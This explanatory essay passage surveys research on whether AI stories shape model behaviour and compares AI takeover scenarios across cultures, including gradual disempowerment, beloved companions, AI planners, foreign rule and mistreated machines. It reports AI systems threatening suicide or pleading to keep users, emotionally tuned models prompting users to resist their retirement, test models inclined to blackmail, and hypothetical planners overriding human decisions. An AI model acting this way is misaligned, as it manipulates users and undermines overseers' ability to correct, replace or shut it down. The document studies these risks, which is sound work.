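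Other researchers found weaker effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports tests of the artificial documents on a larger model. OpenAI added them in midtraining, a stage between a model's basic training and its final training, and then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the good and bad examples still had the expected effects, though the differences were smaller. More realistic tests, in which the model chatted with people or carried out tasks, showed no consistent difference. The model with the bad examples did better on one test of concern for human well-being, while the one with the good examples was less inclined to blackmail. OpenAI describes these as early negative results.

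Baines and colleagues showed how easily later training can override what a model has learned from documents. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a fair set of rules called the Charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They first trained a model on many documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both methods led to the same choice. When the methods later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, that rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the Charter about as often as before.

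Their experiment suggests that a few rewards for the wrong behaviour could affect a model more than a large number of stories, though it was not about AI takeover. Tice's group, Geodesic Research, now describes its method as "not a one-size-fits-all solution". Stories about AI can influence a model, especially in situations that resemble them, but there is only weak evidence that they make finished systems dangerous.

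### Stories in other languages

None of these experiments compared the effects of stories about AI in different languages, and Tice and colleagues trained their models only in English. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model that had learned about robots mostly from Japanese comics or Tamil films would behave differently.

Two studies of language and values are relevant but don't answer the question, because they varied the language in which people used the models, not the stories the models had learned from. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) finds that American and Chinese models reflect the values of the countries where they were developed, and that asking the questions in another language generally made no significant difference. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), which tested groups of interacting models in 16 languages,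 reports that a safety measure can have opposite effects in different languages. Language may therefore matter more to how models behave together than to the values a single model expresses.

A model that speaks many languages may still have learned about AI mainly from English. According to *The Culture Funnel* (2026), text collected from the web overrepresents Western, English-speaking populations, and later training often pushes models further towards dominant cultural norms. Researchers could separate the effects of language and plot by training identical models on Japanese and American robot stories, each in the original and in translation. They would also have to choose which Japanese stories to use, since Tezuka created both the protective Atom and the rebellious Michi.

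## Kinds of scenario that other traditions would add

Anyone who thinks forecasters have overlooked some AI futures has to say which ones. Comparing stories from different traditions on the same few points makes new futures easier to identify than listing plots does. Many plots from other traditions describe familiar dangers. The medieval Japanese tale of household tools that turn murderous ends very differently from *R.U.R.*, but in both, servants attack the people they once served.

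### Five variables

Five variables separate most of the stories and arguments from these traditions:

- who acts: machines, people who use machines, or nobody in particular, because control slips away through many small decisions
- what the machine was to people beforehand: a companion, a servant or a collective partner
- how control passes: by force, by deception, or by handover, in which people give up authority and later cannot take it back
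- whether people consent: not at all, partly (they accept some steps but not the result) or fully
- what people lose: their lives, their self-rule, or their character, meaning the habits and qualities they think make a good life

AI safety researchers already classify takeover scenarios. A 2021 classification compares seven, and defines a takeover as a future in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions. Speed, number and alignment are enough to tell the seven apart. Speed is whether AI abilities jump suddenly, and number is whether one system takes over or many do. Alignment covers which wrong goals the systems pursue and how they acquired them. Developers may have trained a system towards a bad target, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes, or the system may have picked up an unrelated goal during training, such as avoiding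 shutdown.

In the classic scenario, a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than people and seizes power. In the Production Web, a slower scenario by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, many companies' systems maximise output until they use up the water and air that people need. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, imagines systems that steadily improve whatever people measure while human influence fades, with no clear point of no return.

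The classification has no variable for how people related to the machine beforehand or whether they consented. It only partly covers who takes control, how control passes and what people lose. It counts AI systems but not the companies or governments behind them, so it leaves out a state that rules through obedient AI. Its treatment of speed and the point of no return gives some idea of how control passes. The descriptions touch on what people lose, since some of the seven scenarios end in extinction and others may not, but this isn't one of the main variables.

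These omissions make sense for engineers, who need to know how a system acquired the wrong goal and for whom it matters little whether its owner loved it. But the omissions exclude scenarios in which a chatbot has no plans of its own and its users refuse to let anyone turn it off. A later framework, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), describes gradual loss of control along six dimensions, including intent and the number of agents, but it also leaves out consent and the earlier relationship.

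The specialists did not think their scenarios covered everything. In a survey, AI safety and governance researchers assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability of different causes. On average, they gave about half the probability to three of the seven scenarios, 26% to war and misuse, and 25% to other causes.

### Eleven works compared

The table applies the five variables to eleven works, counting the enchanted tools in the *Tsukumogami-ki* as machines. Where the characters avert a disaster, the last column gives what the disaster threatened. The works are illustrations rather than a sample, so the counts cannot show how common any kind of future is in a country's fiction.

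| Work | Who acts | Machine's earlier role | How control passes | Consent | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tsukumogami-ki* | Machines | Servant | Force | None | Lives |
| *R.U.R.* | Machines | Servant | Force | None | Lives |
| *Enthiran* | Machines | Servant | Force | None | Lives |
| Tezuka's *Metropolis* | Machines | Companion | Force | None | Lives |
| *Loss of Sensation* | People | Servant | Force | None | Lives |
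| *Colossus* | Machines | Servant | Force | None | Self-rule |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Machines | Servant | Handover | Partial | Self-rule |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Machines | Servant | Deception | Partial | Lives |
| *The Wandering Earth 2* | Machines | Partner | Deception | Partial | Lives |
| *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* | People | Servant | Handover | Partial | Self-rule |
| The gardener in the *Zhuangzi* | Nobody | Servant | Handover | Full | Character |

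Five variables with three values each allow 243 combinations, though some make no sense. For example, people cannot fully consent to conquest by force. The eleven works cover nine combinations. A Japanese scroll, a Czech play and a Tamil film all fall under the same one, which counts against the idea that each culture has its own kind of AI disaster.

Several of these codings are debatable. If MOSS, the computer in *The Wandering Earth 2*, is a servant rather than a partner, the film belongs in the same category as *AI 2027* and the count falls to eight. It falls to seven if *Metropolis* is more about the slave robots than about Michi, the robot child who leads them.

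Machines act in eight works in the table and begin as servants in nine. Only the gardener's warning involves full consent. No work is about a machine that people love and that never attacks them, or a partner whose growing authority everyone accepts.

### Gradual disempowerment

English-language research has already moved some way beyond rebellious servants. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could lose control of its future even if AI improved slowly and no AI system ever plotted against anyone. (Jan Kulveit works in Prague, so "English-language" refers here to the language and not to the researchers' nationality.)

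Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.

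In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and workers have received around 60% of its income for over a century. The economy therefore consists mostly of people making things for other people. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the buyer earns one too. If companies replaced workers with AI, households would lose their main source of income, and producers would have less reason to supply what households want. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would probably lose business to rivals that let AI make them.

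Culture has a similar safeguard: harmful ideas have always needed human believers, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep such an idea going. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems.

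States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government funded by taxes from AI companies, and whose police were machines, would have even less reason to listen to its citizens.

People might hope that one system would correct another, for example that the state would share out the wealth AI produces. This would protect their incomes but make them dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

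Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have little influence. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who produce more elaborate art and share it more widely than ever, yet have little power within modern states. The comparison illustrates the outcome well but omits that those peoples lost their power largely through conquest. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems put these resources to more profitable use, and humanity might then die out.

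Each AI system in this account may do exactly what its operators ask, so making individual systems obedient would not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output and of major corporate decisions. They also suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps because any country that adopts them gives up some growth. They write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. David Duvenaud, one of the group, had still not heard an especially plausible path on which human interests survive after a later workshop on the subject, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

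Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in this account hardly fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. He expects some people to defend AI because their jobs depend on it, and others to organise against it because it took theirs. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before anyone builds such AI.

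History supports his claim that people resist, but it is less clear that resistance would change the result. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict and suppress protest. Industrial strikes also work only while employers need the strikers.

### Five regions to add

The fact that someone has imagined a future in a story doesn't show that it is likely. Forecasters would need evidence from outside fiction to estimate the likelihood of each of the five regions in the next table.

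| Region | Who acts | Machine's earlier role | How control passes | Consent | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected companions | People | Companion | Handover | Partial | Self-rule |
| A trusted planner | Machines | Partner | Handover | Partial | Self-rule |
| A shared community | Nobody | Partner | Handover | Full | Self-rule |
| Foreign rule through AI | People | Servant | Handover | Partial | Self-rule |
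| Mistreated machines | Machines | Partner | Force | None | Lives |

Not all of these scenarios are AI takeovers. Under foreign rule, people remain in control, though not the people who should be. In another scenario, a community freely consents to being led by AI.

#### Companions that people will not switch off

Japan's stories of robot friends and its funerals for robot dogs suggest a scenario in which people become too attached to an AI system to let it be removed. A company sells an AI companion, and millions of people come to rely on it for comfort and advice. When the company or a regulator decides that the companion is harmful and should be withdrawn, its users protest, sue and vote until the decision is reversed. After several such defeats, no politician dares to propose removing a popular AI system, even one that handles its users' money and votes. This could happen without any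 planning by the companion, but the same public support would also protect a misaligned system.

The first steps toward this kind of scenario came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a warm and flattering model behind ChatGPT, with the cooler GPT-5. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that users attributed a "soul" to the old model and described losing it as losing a unique individual. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash was so strong that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. The paper also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern.

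Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the change to ChatGPT. They did the same for Replika, a companion app that removed erotic role play in February 2023 after an Italian regulator raised concerns about children, for a total of 54,861 posts. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) reports that the share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT and from 13% to 38% for Replika. Reddit users are not typical of the public, and De Freitas expects most people to react less strongly.

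Some users did more than grieve. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the movement to keep GPT-4o, found that 6,262 posts, about 11% of those the researchers could classify, were about collective action. OpenAI still retired the model in February 2026, despite a petition with more than 20,000 signatures, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI retires ChatGPT-4o, leaving loyal users grappling with loss*. Only about 0.1% of customers were still using it daily, so the company had little to lose. A company would find it harder to retire a companion with a hundred times as many devoted users.

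AI companions can also make it harder for users to leave them. IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* describes a University of Washington preprint about 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI. Some of the systems produced pleas for affection, and one produced a threat of suicide when its user suggested breaking up. This behavior may only be imitating human lovers, but if a system did it with millions of users, it could strongly affect a decision to withdraw that system from service.

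This future could begin outside Japan. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning over the loss of "a friend of my heart" and an English-speaking user who felt they had lost a companion. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes and rate it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). Ratings averaged 3.29 across Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States, and 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil. In a second experiment in six countries, a warmer and more human-sounding version clearly raised the ratings in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Japan, India or Egypt.

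English-language researchers have discussed parts of this future. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to supply affection that people cannot easily get from one another, and note that some people already campaign against the stigma of romance with AI. Jedlička adds that people can also turn against a system that seems to limit their freedom, so companions may gain opponents as well as defenders. Researchers have given less attention to the later steps, in which users' loyalty makes systems politically impossible to remove. These steps would become more plausible if a government left a system it considered dangerous in service because voters loved it, and less plausible if companies kept retiring popular models and most users moved on.

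#### A planner that overrules people for the common good

MOSS in *The Wandering Earth 2* and Nozomi, the medical system in *AI Amok*, both have power because a country in trouble needs them. They suggest a future in which a government gives an AI system limited authority in an emergency. Its decisions save lives and make those of politicians look slow and selfish, so people extend its authority and stop checking its work. Then the system decides on a measure that people reject, such as moving a city or withholding treatment from the old, and carries it out anyway. Nobody can stop it without also shutting down the hospitals and the power supply.

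Much of this is familiar to English-language readers from the stories "The Evitable Conflict" and "With Folded Hands". Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. At first, this might reduce crime and corruption and improve public services.

The Chinese and Japanese films add scenarios in which officials are already willing to sacrifice some people for the rest. An AI planner that did the same would be continuing human policy, and many citizens might agree with it, which makes it harder to say when control has passed to the AI.

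The Japanese AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa considers the best version of this future in *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism* (2024). He accepts that a superintelligence could dominate the world and leave people in a subordinate role, but argues that human welfare would probably be safe if the superintelligence were altruistic towards all beings that can feel. However, he acknowledges Bostrom's thesis that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system need not be kind.

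Records of ordinary decisions could show whether a country is moving in this direction. If officials overruled an AI adviser less often even though its mistakes had not become rarer, its authority would be growing without justification. A law that made its recommendations binding would be stronger evidence. The danger would be smaller in a country that regularly ran its hospitals and power grid without the system, since officials there could still reject its recommendations without disrupting those services.

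#### A community whose human members lose their say

The idea of machines as members of a shared order has several sources, including the Cree circle of kinship and the Daoist hope for harmony with superhuman beings. In China, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put the idea in the title of a paper, *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*. Such a community could go wrong even if no one broke a promise.

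In one scenario, a town admits AI systems to its council, with duties on both sides. The AI members read every document, remember every precedent and never miss a meeting. People learn that the AI members are usually right and begin to defer to them. The town adds more AI members because there is more work than volunteers, and proposals become too complicated for people to judge. Human members still speak and vote, but their votes no longer affect the outcome. Everyone has consented to each step, and the AI members may still be looking after the town very well.

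Yamakawa wants people to prepare for a world in which AI is already in charge. Yamakawa (2024), in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, calls the new field post-singularity symbiosis. The singularity here is the arrival of superintelligence, and the field would study how people could survive alongside it and keep their values as far as possible. He bases it on three premises:

1. Superintelligence will probably arrive, and people will not be able to control it as they wish.
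2. A superintelligence that lasts will want to preserve its software and hardware, which is an application of instrumental convergence.
3. People should try to keep their present values as far as the first two premises allow.

Yamakawa divides the research into three areas. Researchers would study superintelligence, for instance by simulating societies of AI agents to see what ethics they develop and estimating when AI would no longer need people. They would also try to guide it towards altruism. Finally, they would help people adapt by finding purposes other than work and building decentralised societies that no single AI system could dominate. One suggestion is to bluff a superintelligence into thinking that people can switch it off, though Yamakawa warns that this could destroy trust. His ten draft principles ask people to treat AI as a partner and to protect human dignity "even under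 the control of AI".

In June 2025 Yamakawa published a manifesto, which he describes in *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* as replacing the relation of master and servant with partnership. *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* summarises his plans for AI systems that police other AI systems and for a treaty of mutual benefit between people and AI. People would govern at first, then people and AI together, and then AI. The imaginary town follows the same path, but Yamakawa proposes it as an orderly transition.

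When someone at that event asked what people could offer AI, he answered that living societies have built up robustness and redundancy over a long time, and that AI could learn from them. This gives people a weak bargaining position, because an AI system would no longer need them once it had learned this.

A reader of *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* objected that people cannot live as equals with a superintelligence unless they first solve alignment or control. Another reader replied that the manifesto also supports more work on both and doesn't promise equality. It looks for ways to preserve some human flourishing if control fails. Planning for that is reasonable, but such a plan would still depend on the superintelligence's goodwill.

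Yamakawa acknowledges that Japanese culture must have influenced his idea, but his sources are largely English-language works, including Bostrom's and Omohundro's. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023), translated from Japanese, also cites Bostrom. Japanese scenarios are therefore not a separate tradition that English-language researchers have yet to discover.

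Kulveit and colleagues cover the human loss of influence in this future well, but the machines they describe mostly replace people in jobs and institutions. They say less about machines that people accept as members with duties of their own. To test whether those duties make a difference, researchers could set up groups of people and AI agents that share a budget, and measure over several months how often a human objection changes the outcome. This future would look less threatening if people kept their influence as the AI agents became more capable, and more threatening if people's influence fell even in groups whose rules protected it.

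#### Foreign companies and states that rule through AI

Birhane's essay on Africa and the work on decolonial AI describe a future in which AI stays under human control. A country without advanced AI buys a foreign system for its tax office, clinics and courts. Local experts find other work, and within a few years nobody in the country could build a replacement. The supplier or its government then wants a change in the country's laws and hints that the service might stop, and parliament passes the change. The country still holds elections, but people abroad now make its important decisions.

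A supplier can also influence a country without making threats. Jedlička points out that early training choices can leave lasting traces in later models. He cites reports of Chinese models that refuse politically sensitive questions, and Elon Musk's promotion of his company's chatbot, Grok, as "anti-woke". A school system that used either would import some of its supplier's politics.

Many English-language works discuss this future, much of the writing by African and Indigenous scholars, but takeover forecasters usually treat it as a separate subject. *AI 2027* comes closest to covering it, in the ending where a small group of Americans commands the most powerful AI. Kulveit and colleagues mention that power could concentrate among a few people but focus on power that passes to AI. The two dangers can also combine. If a supplier lost control of its AI, every country that depended on it would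 lose control too, without having made any of the decisions that led to the loss.

This kind of scenario requires fewer new AI abilities than the others, and some of its early steps, such as heavy dependence on imported software, have already happened. The later steps would seem more likely if a supplier or its government won a concession by cutting off a public service or threatening to. They would seem less likely if countries showed that they could change suppliers within months or run capable models on their own computers.

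#### Conflict over machines that deserve respect

The Lakota artist Suzanne Kite objects to enslaving any object, and slave robots revolt in Tezuka's *Metropolis*. Both suggest a future in which machines are owed respect and don't get it. In that future, companies build systems that may have interests of their own, but the law treats these systems as property. Owners overwork, insult or delete them. Some people side with the machines and hide them or sabotage their owners, while governments defend the owners. The machines may then join the fight, or people may fight one another over them. In the table, the machines count as partners because Kite would regard them as relatives whom people had wrongly treated as servants.

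English-language fiction has told this story many times, from *Blade Runner* to *The Animatrix*, but technical scenarios seldom include mistreatment. The violence in these stories is often more about people than machines. In a dissertation that discusses Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Sexton reads robots' bodies as places where characters relive human traumas.

Yoshinori Okamoto, who works with Yamakawa on post-singularity symbiosis, considers rights for AI an important part of living with superintelligence. Jedlička mentions a danger to people too, since children who grow up ordering submissive machines around might become crueller to one another.

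The conflict could start even if the machines felt nothing. In *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, warns that AI systems will make believable claims about their suffering and that many people will feel compelled to help. He argues that developers deliberately design systems to seem conscious and should stop. If he is right that the feelings are an illusion, giving the machines rights would be a mistake that could make them harder to switch off, but if he is wrong, refusing would be a serious injustice. People could fight over this long before anyone knew the answer.

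If campaigners broke the law to protect AI systems, that would be good evidence that people might fight over machines, but not that the machines would rebel. Researchers could begin to test whether machines would rebel by treating copies of one model well or badly and then giving them all the same chance to disobey. If the copies behaved differently, the model could have learned from fiction that abused robots take revenge, so researchers would have to repeat the test on a model whose training text contained no such stories.
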